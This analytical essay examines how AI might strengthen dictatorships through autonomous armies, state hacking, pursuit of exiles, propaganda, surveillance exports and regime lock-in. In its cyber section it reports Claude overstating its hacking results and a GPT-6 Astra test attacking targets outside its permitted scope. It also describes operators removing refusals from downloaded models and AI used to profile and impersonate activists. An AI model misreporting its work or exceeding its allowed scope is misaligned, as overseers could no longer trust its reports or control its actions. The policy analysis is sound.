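Why do some dictatorships with plenty of soldiers and good weapons fight badly? Caitlin Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, looks at how armies promote officers, train, arrange command and manage information. Regimes that fear coups tend to do all four in ways that waste their strength. Alexander Downes gives a similar list in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of a book on dictators and war. Autonomous weapons might ease each problem:

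| Practice | What a ruler who fears a coup does | What autonomous weapons might change |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Replaces able officers with loyal but incompetent ones | Software supplies some of the missing skill |
| Training | Allows few realistic exercises, since troops who can seize a city can seize his | Developers train the machines in simulations |
| Command | Keeps even small decisions for himself | Machines act at once within limits he has set |
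| Information | Forbids officers in adjacent units to talk to one another | Machines share targets while their officers stay apart |

Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, one of Talmadge's cases, suggests how much a ruler could gain by relaxing precautions against a coup. For years Saddam Hussein's army fought poorly despite having more and better equipment than Iran's. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he promoted more capable officers and gave some units proper training. In April 1988 those units retook Faw in less than two days. However, Saddam didn't need AI to relax his precautions. He did it because he feared losing the war more than he feared his officers. A ruler in that position today could do the same, so AI would be most useful to a ruler who fears defeat and his officers equally.

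An authoritarian ruler might also coup-proof his robot forces, because a brigade that can take a foreign city can take his own capital. He might make the brigade stop unless it receives a new code from the palace every day. An enemy could then disable it by jamming the signal.

Poor information could also limit the gain. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because of favourable institutions around it, which war often lacks. A regime whose agencies spy on each other is especially likely to lack them. Downes notes that before the Six-Day War of 1967, Egypt's intelligence services were so busy watching President Nasser and his allies that they had learned little about the Israeli army. An AI targeting system that relied on their information would have had the same gaps.

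Military power is where autocracies have the best chance of gaining on democracies. Many autocracies weaken their armies to prevent coups, which most democracies do not do, and autonomous forces could reduce the need for this. A personalist ruler would gain most, and a ruling party with firm control of its officers would gain less. This is an inference from how human armies behave, since no dictator has yet fought a war with a mostly autonomous force.

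### Command from the palace

Officers sometimes start wars their governments do not want. In 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army provoked a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's direct orders, and field commanders kept advancing after he announced a policy of restraint. In 1967 Egypt's military chief sent troops into the Sinai without consulting Nasser. Machines that moved only on orders from the capital would have prevented both actions, so tighter command could make some authoritarian states less likely to enter unwanted wars.

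China's leaders have a further reason to want AI in command. Their army has complained for years of the "five incapables", meaning that some of its officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 of the army's AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found private companies and civilian universities working alongside the old state arms makers.

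Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. These figures are the researchers' own and measure only speed. It is much harder to check whether the scenarios resembled a real war, especially since China's army last fought a major one in 1979. Contract notices are also limited evidence, because they show what the army wants to buy, which may differ from what its units can use.

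A strong headquarters is also a good target. Precision strikes in Ukraine have killed several Russian generals, and Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called the country "the graveyard of command posts". *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that China plans to attack American command networks in the same way and recommends smaller staffs supported by AI.

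Central control also slows military strikes. If a target stays in one place for three minutes and the ruler needs five to approve a strike, the strike comes too late. The ruler could approve a class of targets in advance, but then a machine decides which targets fit that class. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the pace of war might eventually exceed what humans can follow, a point that some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity". He thinks this could take several decades.

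Armies that trust their junior officers use mission command, under which subordinates make their own decisions within a superior's guidelines. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study by Burdette for the American research organisation RAND, favours this approach even when AI is available. Mission command should suit democracies better than authoritarian governments, and some of the experts in Breaking Defense's article agree.

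AI might let a dictator who distrusts his officers delegate decisions to machines instead. He would gain some of the speed of mission command, in which subordinates decide how to carry out their orders, while keeping his authority. But machines would then be making decisions near other countries' ships and aircraft with nobody present to notice a mistake. RAND researchers have a similar worry about human officers, expecting that mission command could make Chinese forces more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis.

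### Cyber operations with fewer experts

The best evidence that AI can do a state's hacking comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If those figures are right and human work was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns.

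Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes overstated its success, reporting passwords that did not work or describing public information as secret, so people had to check its results. China denied involvement. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to confirm its account. The group used experts to set up the system, so the case is stronger evidence that AI can amplify the work of skilled hackers than that it can replace them.

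Government tests in 2026 suggest that the need for experts in cyberattacks is falling. In April the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. In May the institute reported that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. The April simulation had no active defenders, which a ministry or power company would normally have. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advised policymakers to prepare for AI that plans and executes such attacks, but acknowledged that nobody knew how capable it would be or when it would arrive.

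A state that uses autonomous AI for cyberattacks may also struggle to control what the AI attacks. In a September test reported by The Next Web, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, running with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. A government that used such a system against a neighbour's ministry might find that it had also attacked an American company. Human hackers make this mistake too. In 2017, malware that Russian hackers aimed at Ukraine spread to firms around the world.

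States with few hackers have the most to gain from AI relative to their current capabilities. China and Russia already employ many hackers, so for them AI mainly adds scale. Defenders gain too, and American organisations usually get the best American models first. Attackers who depend on those models risk losing access, as the Chinese group did when Anthropic closed its accounts.

A chapter by the political scientist James Fearon in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, suggests that the threat of cyber intrusion could discourage military attacks. Commanders who suspect that an enemy is inside their networks cannot be confident that a complicated operation will work. If both sides have this doubt, both have a reason not to attack. If only one side can clear out intruders while disabling the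 other's communications, it has a considerable advantage for as long as that lasts.

### The same AI, unequal gains

Two states that adopt the same AI can end up further apart in military power. Suppose that each day State A can find 500 targets and deliver 200 drones to the front, while State B can find 200 targets and deliver 500 drones. If each drone hits one target, both states hit 200 targets a day. If AI then triples the number of targets each state finds, State A still hits 200 because it has no more drones, while State B hits 500.

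| | Targets found per day | Drones delivered per day | Targets hit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A before AI | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| State A after AI | 1,500 | 200 | 200 |
| State B before AI | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| State B after AI | 600 | 500 | 500 |

State A has better targeting than State B but gains nothing from it, because it was short of drones. The two states started out equal, and State B now hits two and a half times as many targets as State A.

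China resembles State B in a long war. It accounts for more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing and makes most of the parts in small drones, including many that Russia and Ukraine use against each other. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be to make arms production far more efficient. A government would first have to overcome conflicts between factories, ministries and armed services, and its success may depend more on the government than on the AI. Logistics would limit even China. To invade Taiwan, it would have to move an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and better software would not give it more ships.

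The United States has most of the best chips and far more allies than China, whose only formal defence treaty is with North Korea. US allies supply bases, artillery shells and chipmaking machines. Chip restrictions probably limit an authoritarian state's cyber agents more than its drones, because the agents need many expensive processors while each drone needs only one cheap one. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone that chose its own targets using an American-designed chip, which Russia had obtained despite sanctions.

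Analysts who study how advanced AI would affect the balance of power mostly do not predict which country would gain the most power. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a RAND newsletter, introduces eight scenarios that RAND published in July 2025. In two of them, the outcome depends on how widely the technology spreads. In "Cold War 2", many groups develop AGI and America's rivals, especially China, grow stronger. In "The New '90s", development stays concentrated and the United States pulls ahead of every other country.

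*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that having AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it would sometimes fail. The paper also lists losing control of the AI as one way a state could lose power by building it.

### Whether a lead could be decisive

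Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a much stronger conclusion in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which could then fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a state two years ahead would have weapons more than 20 years ahead of its rival's. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition destroyed thousands of Iraqi tanks and lost a few dozen of its own. He thinks even nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because the leader could find its submarines, destroy its missiles and intercept any that remained. He therefore wants the United States to reach superintelligence well before China.

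Fearon disagrees, mostly because of nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, about 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy. In an earlier age any great power could have overrun it, but its nuclear forces make an invasion far too dangerous, however many tanks or robots the invader has. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome may therefore outbid a stronger one.

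To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop all of them in flight. If the rival has 200 separate launchers and an attack has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97 percent against each launcher. It would have to trust that estimate without ever having tried the attack, while the defender added decoys and moved its submarines.

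The calculation treats every launcher as a separate problem, but a cyberattack might disable many at once. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Jim Mitre of RAND described AI that could, in a single attack, disable an enemy's ability to strike back through cyberspace. If a similar attack worked against nuclear command systems, 200 launchers could fail together. Fearon answers that such a failure would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone repaired the system. Governments can also isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. Fearon adds that even perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear weapon delivered by other means.

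Fearon's argument about the survival of nuclear-armed states is persuasive, but it is much less reassuring for their neighbours. Nuclear weapons protect Russia and China from invasion whatever they do to countries without them. He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China in the first days of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves to fire. Both sides in Ukraine have suffered heavy losses this way. An authoritarian state could therefore gain considerable local power from AI without coming close to the dominance that Aschenbrenner describes.

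### Sabotage as deterrence

A government that believes a rival could gain a decisive lead might attack to prevent it, even if no such lead is possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this danger to restrain states. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As in the situation that Barnett and Scher describe, the threat of sabotage would deter each state from pursuing such a lead. Sabotage could escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that this situation may soon exist, and denies that it is calling for attacks on laboratories.

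*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but finds several weaknesses. Sabotage would probably slow AI development without stopping it for good, and any attack could start a larger conflict. The threat also depends on projects being easy to damage. If both sides protected their data centres well enough against hackers and saboteurs, a government could only stop a rival's project with missiles, and would have to choose between bombing another nuclear power and letting the project continue.

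A dictator might also be bad at judging when to act. Nuclear deterrence depends on a fairly clear event, such as a missile launch, but a bid for AI dominance could look like an ordinary commercial training run. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true, and that covert attacks are hard to punish because the victim may not know who carried them out. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. These problems affect democracies too, but a ruler whose intelligence chiefs fear him is more likely to get reports that match his suspicions.

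Governments could reduce the temptation to move first by making the first move less valuable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare countermeasures to its adversaries' new weapons. A country that could survive being temporarily weaker would have less reason to panic about a rival's progress, and the rival would gain less by attacking it.

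### Rulers who hear only good news

Whether a dictator uses his new machines depends partly on who can remove him for losing. Jessica Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, found that authoritarian regimes differ a great deal in how often they start conflicts, and that civilian regimes with powerful elites are no more belligerent than democracies. In her later book, the subject of the roundtable, she sorts regimes by whether the leader answers to other insiders and whether he is a civilian or a soldier:

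| | Leader answers to insiders | Nobody can hold the leader to account |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine, such as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev | Boss, such as Saddam Hussein |
| Military | Junta, such as Argentina in the early 1980s | Strongman, such as Nasser, in Weeks's view |

Bosses and Strongmen started significantly more disputes than democracies or Machines did. They also lost a larger share of their wars and were more likely to stay in office after a defeat. Saddam Hussein, for example, lost the Gulf War and ruled for another 12 years. Machines won about as often as democracies. Juntas started more disputes than Machines, but the evidence on how well they did is less clear.

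Flattery and impunity make each other worse. Suppose that a ruler values victory at 100 and defeat at −150. War is worthwhile for him if his chance of winning is above 60 percent. In general, if he gains *G* by winning and loses *L* by losing, he should fight only if his chance is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose an autocrat has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, but his advisers tell him it is 65 percent to please him, and that is enough for him to attack. If his colleagues would depose him after a defeat, he might require an 80 percent chance, and the same flattery would not lead him to war. AI could make him more likely to attack by repeating his officials' optimism in numbers that look impartial. It could also lower the chance of winning he requires, by giving him guards who would protect him after a defeat.

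Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* explains Russia's invasion with a model in which repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he ever falls, so he puts even more weight on loyalty and ends up badly informed. Farrell and colleagues fear that AI trained on a regime's own data would make this problem worse. Kreps hopes that AGI could instead improve prediction and prevent misunderstandings between states. But even if predictions improve, rulers may ignore them, as they have often ignored good warnings. Rulers would also struggle to tell which forecasts to trust because, as Fearon notes, there is almost no data for testing a prediction about a particular war.

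Hein Goemans, another of the reviewers, argues that a leader who expects to lose power anyway may gamble on a war, because victory could save him and defeat would leave him little worse off. AI that kept such a ruler safe in peacetime would remove this motive, but if it also kept him safe after a defeat, he would lose his main reason for caution. A dictator would be least likely to start a war if his colleagues would remove him only for losing one. Machines that obey only him would make that arrangement hard to keep.

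Weeks's statistics cover 1946 to 1999, before anyone had autonomous weapons, and Downes doubts that her categories are complete. In imperial Japan, a civilian prime minister could lose office for opposing a war the army wanted. Replacing officers with machines might make a government like that more peaceful.

Weeks classed China after 1976 as a Machine. On that basis, Dan Reiter, who introduced the roundtable in 2016, thought China was generally unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Xi Jinping has since abolished the presidency's term limits and purged most of the Central Military Commission. If China is becoming a Boss regime, Weeks's findings predict that it will take more risks abroad, even if AI does not strengthen its army.

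## Repression, propaganda and surveillance exports abroad

Governments can also use AI against people in other countries without sending soldiers or breaking into networks. They can use it to pursue exiles or try to change what foreigners think, and they can sell other rulers AI tools for watching their own citizens.

### Pursuing exiles

A Soviet agent spent about two years getting close to Leon Trotsky's household before killing Trotsky in Mexico in 1940. Few exiles were worth that much effort. In *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) argue that AI speeds up the existing practice of pursuing critics abroad and extends it to more people. They acknowledge that the evidence is incomplete, partly because reporting is risky for victims.

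Suppose a government wants to follow 20,000 exiles and one analyst can follow 50. It needs 400 analysts who can read the exiles' languages. If software reads everything and selects only the 400 most active exiles for analysts to follow, the government needs eight analysts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most detailed case. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to look for informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Other software copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these messages into profiles that noted who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. It also drafted messages in the local dialect, checked whether they were convincing while playing the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, and translated the replies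 as they arrived. The operator offered to pay for reports on the units. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

| Step | What AI did in a reported case | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Analysed hundreds of thousands of posts for an Iranian unit, which chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor | Decide what to do about the 39 |
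| Profiling | Noted which people in the Syrian case had relatives in Xinjiang | Reach those relatives |
| Contacting | Wrote in dialect and translated replies | Probably take over as case officer |
| Threatening or smearing | Produced a deepfake video of Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur campaigner in the United States | Spread the video |

Threats are the hardest step to automate. Anthropic points out that only China's domestic security services could use a target's relatives in Xinjiang as leverage. A message saying "we know where your mother lives" is frightening because police can visit her. A government without loyal police at home would gain much less from an agent that writes such messages.

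Anthropic also reports that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs once needed many teams of analysts, but is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. This shows how much labour AI can save, but not how many of the investigations were accurate. An office that can open thousands of investigations with little effort has less reason to check each one.

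OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused operators' requests for insults aimed at Li Ying, an exiled Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". But an operator who runs a downloaded model on his own computers can avoid the developer's monitoring and remove many of the model's refusals. OpenAI says that China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese models run in this way. The developers' reports therefore cover only operators who used American models and got caught, so they don't show how common such operations are.

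Opponents of authoritarian governments use the same methods. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and talk to his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an imitation. They also profiled people inside Iran by city, age and arrest history. The operation may have helped the group find recruits, but it also gave Iranians a reason to doubt the identity of fellow dissidents online, and that distrust helps the regime.

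### Propaganda and its audience

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported on its leaked internal documents, which total 399 pages according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The company reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong in 2020, used fake Facebook accounts to praise China's zero-Covid policy, and recommended messages to weaken Taiwan's ruling party before the 2024 election, according to the AI Incident Database (2025). GovConExec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns* reports that GoLaxy also built profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders.

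Researchers disagree about how far GoLaxy got beyond preparing for propaganda by tracking accounts and recommending messages. Vanderbilt University (2025), whose researchers found the documents, says the company "apparently deployed" sophisticated campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, reports that the fake accounts in the documents were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake people on Facebook and was short of money. Defense One (2025) reports that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company, though GoLaxy worked with senior party, military and intelligence bodies.

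GoLaxy belongs to a large industry that sells Chinese officials software to monitor and steer online opinion. Most of its customers are in China, including universities, hospitals and courts that have to respond quickly to public criticism. Paid commenters in China work alongside censors who can delete opposing posts, but abroad they have to compete with those posts and avoid detection by the platforms. GoLaxy gives each fake person a single device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, which makes the accounts harder to detect but harder to multiply. These companies also compete for contracts (Schneier 2025, *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*), so they have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

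OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

| Operation | What it produced | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns against US data centres, tariffs and technology policy | Short comments, cartoons and edited images on X | Category One; most posts got little or no engagement |
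| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, and posts in six languages | Category Three; channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards spread some of it |
| An operation linked to UAE officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts, a copied Swiss charity and ghostwritten UN testimony | Category Three; no confirmation that the testimony reached its audience |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceover scripts | From a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast copy that went on air |

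OpenAI's finding that the Chinese campaigns had almost no audience is fairly credible because it works against the company's interest in portraying critics of data centres as foreign agents. The Russian operators did better because they already had broadcasters and readers, and AI mainly saved them editorial labour. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

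Large view counts may not help measure an operation's effect, because views can be faked. One commercial platform that Anthropic shut down let users set how many artificial views a post should receive, and someone requested a million for the Malaysian prime minister's account. But propaganda can succeed through volume alone, without persuading anyone. Ohlberg notes that even crude networks can flood a discussion at a sensitive moment or report a critic's posts until the platform removes them.

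### How persuasive AI can be

AI can be very persuasive when people agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

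| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

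The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which would help a propagandist who doesn't care about accuracy. But the Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's report mostly posted short comments, which give AI little room to use its advantage in length.

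The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

A foreign government would have trouble recreating these conditions. The participants volunteered, were paid, and typically talked for 14 minutes. If an operation contacted a million people abroad and one in 200 agreed to such a conversation, 5,000 people would take part. If each of them were still 1.9 points more favourable months later, average opinion among the million would have moved by about a hundredth of a point. Repeated conversations might do more, but the experiments did not test them.

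Persuading a Taiwanese voter to support unification is probably harder than changing a stranger's mind about a domestic policy. She has heard Beijing's case many times, along with replies from people she trusts, and may think her safety depends on the outcome. Still, the AI beat the human persuaders on all ten British policies, and it persuaded 48 percent of those who had initially disagreed, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of humans. That suggests it can do more than encourage people who already agree.

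### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports substantially more surveillance AI, such as face recognition, than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it from China, especially after domestic unrest. These imports coincide with a broader decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions.

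Surveillance exports might strengthen the buyer's regime, give the seller influence, or simply follow demand. Rulers buy just after unrest, which suggests that demand drives the trade. But demand alone does not explain why they buy from China. Beraja and colleagues found no similar tilt towards autocracies in AI exports from the United States or in China's exports of other frontier technologies. The second finding makes it unlikely that cheap loans and good relations with Beijing are the whole explanation. Chinese companies may simply be better at making surveillance products, or more willing to sell them to an unpopular government's police.

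The link between surveillance exports and declining institutions is weaker evidence that the exports strengthen regimes. A ruler afraid of losing power might buy cameras, dismiss judges and close newspapers in the same year, so institutions would decline around the time of the purchase even if the cameras had no effect. Evidence from China suggests that face recognition can reduce local unrest, but a government without China's police and neighbourhood committees might benefit less from it.

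In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, reported that 11 African governments had so far spent a combined total of more than $2 billion on "smart city" surveillance. Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*, lists them as Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and says that China is by far the largest supplier to African governments. Nigeria spent more than $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026).

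Bencherif writes in an opinion essay for Global Voices that the institute's researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime, and that the cameras are concentrated where opposition parties organise or protests have taken place. That suggests governments use them for political control, but it doesn't show that the control works. Voters in Senegal and Mauritius, which are both on the list, replaced their governments in 2024. Cameras may be more useful to rulers who can falsify the vote count.

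### What the sellers gain

Loans from Chinese lenders require governments to buy Chinese technology and services, according to the institute's finding quoted in Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). The political scientist Bulelani Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, calls the result a "leasing" of African sovereignty. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) puts more weight on the buyers' reasons, including affordable systems and local security problems, though it warns of hidden access built into the equipment.

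These accounts are compatible, since a government may choose a Chinese system for its own reasons and still need Chinese engineers to repair it ten years later. That dependence could give Beijing influence, but to show that Beijing has used it, researchers would need cases in which a buyer changed a policy to keep its cameras running. Spending and trade figures don't record such cases.

Buyers can limit this dependence by using several suppliers. Iran has bought Chinese cameras and filtering equipment as well as FindFace, a Russian face-recognition system, according to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance*. Many sellers are based in democracies. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) reported that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together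 spent at least $1 billion a year on digital surveillance contracts with companies from the United States, Britain, the European Union, Israel and China. That figure covers more kinds of surveillance than the 2026 count, so comparing the two does not give China's share of the market. Still, a ruler whom Beijing refused could probably buy much of what he wanted elsewhere.

Companies in democracies are also working on newer systems. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, political leaning and social group, and write briefings in formal Arabic, probably for customers in the Gulf. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that its later stages had reached real targets.

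Russia and China now also offer language models abroad. In June 2026 a senior executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, told Reuters that the bank was offering developing countries models that would respect "local values". Russia may struggle to compete with China's open models, since the Russian technology company Yandex has itself built on one. But Beijing cannot withdraw a model that a government has downloaded, so the model gives it less leverage than a camera network that needs maintenance.

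However, a model can spread its developer's political positions to people who never see a fake account. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by choosing which positions their models argue for. If a Kenyan newspaper builds its chatbot on a Chinese model, readers who ask about Taiwan may get Beijing's answer without anyone at the newspaper noticing.

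## Whether a regime could become permanent

A ruler might use AI to stay in power much longer and still eventually lose it, whereas nobody could ever remove a permanent regime. Lock-in means that a regime or its goals become so secure that they persist for a very long time. *What is lock-in* compares several definitions, including a stricter one from the physicist Jess Riedel that requires a single AI decision-maker at the top of the world order, with values that do not change.

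Most writers on this subject worry about totalitarian regimes, which force the whole population to submit completely to the state. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls such a regime stable if it lasts for centuries or millennia. No such regime has come close to lasting that long. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for 12, while North Korea's Kim family has ruled since 1948.

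### How long a regime can expect to last

If a regime has the same chance *h* of falling every year, it lasts 1/*h* years on average, and its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

| Chance of falling each year | Average duration | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 20 years | 0.6 percent | practically zero |
| 1 percent | 100 years | 37 percent | about 1 in 23,000 |
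| 0.1 percent | 1,000 years | 90 percent | 37 percent |

A ruler who used AI to cut the yearly risk of his regime falling from 5 percent to 1 percent would make it last five times as long on average. The regime would still almost certainly fall within a thousand years, and even a smaller risk would eventually bring it down if the risk stayed constant.

A regime has any chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of falling shrinks towards zero, and does so fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total over the whole future. Suppose the risk is 5 percent a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The regime then has about a 36 percent chance of never falling. If the risk is instead 1/(*n* + 19) in year *n*, it also starts at 5 percent, and it drops below 0.1 percent within a thousand years, but it shrinks too slowly. The chance of surviving *n* years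 is 19/(*n* + 19), which is 16 percent after a century and 2 percent after a millennium, and keeps falling towards zero.

Old regimes tend to look safer than young ones, but this doesn't show that regimes become safer with age. If 50 fragile regimes each had a 5 percent chance of collapsing every year and 50 sturdy ones each had a 1 percent chance, about four fragile regimes and 30 sturdy ones would be left after 50 years. The average yearly risk would have fallen from 3 percent to about 1.5 percent, although each regime's own risk had stayed the same.

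### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" is an influential account of how totalitarian regimes end. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, some lost wars against foreign powers, and others softened under new leaders, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev after Stalin's death. The new leaders did this partly because they knew that people in freer countries lived better.

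Caplan blames the Soviet collapse largely on loss of belief. In a 2010 Econlib post, he argued that half-hearted communists like Mikhail Gorbachev were not ruthless enough to keep power. He thought Stalin would have murdered a few million people to stay in power.

This leaves totalitarian rulers with a dilemma, which Caplan described in extracts from his chapter for Econlib (2005). For their regimes to last, they need successors who still believe in the system. But to keep up with freer rivals, they have to let those potential successors see the outside world, which may destroy their belief.

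Nobody can test what Stalin would have done in 1989, and China does not fit the theory neatly. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping gave up much of the party's control over daily life, but the party still governs. A change of leader can therefore end totalitarianism without ending the regime.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman offers more systematic evidence that succession matters. He finds that economic development leads to more democratic government, but mostly after the sitting leader falls from power. In the short run, faster growth helps the leader stay in power. Spain modernised for years under Francisco Franco without political reform, then held free elections within two years of his death. If AI kept such a leader in office indefinitely, or replaced him permanently, a country like Spain might never get that chance to democratise.

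### Goals that outlive the ruler

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could preserve a ruler's goals after his death. Computers can store information without error by keeping many copies and correcting any that change. An institution run by AI could therefore keep an exact record of a set of goals, or of an AI system that holds them. It could have copies of the system check one another, and restore an earlier version if a later one's goals had drifted. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could feasibly pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but not that this is likely.

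Their argument, applied to a dictator, needs five premises:

| Premise | Level of AI it requires |
|---|---|
| A record of the ruler's goals survives unchanged | None beyond ordinary digital storage |
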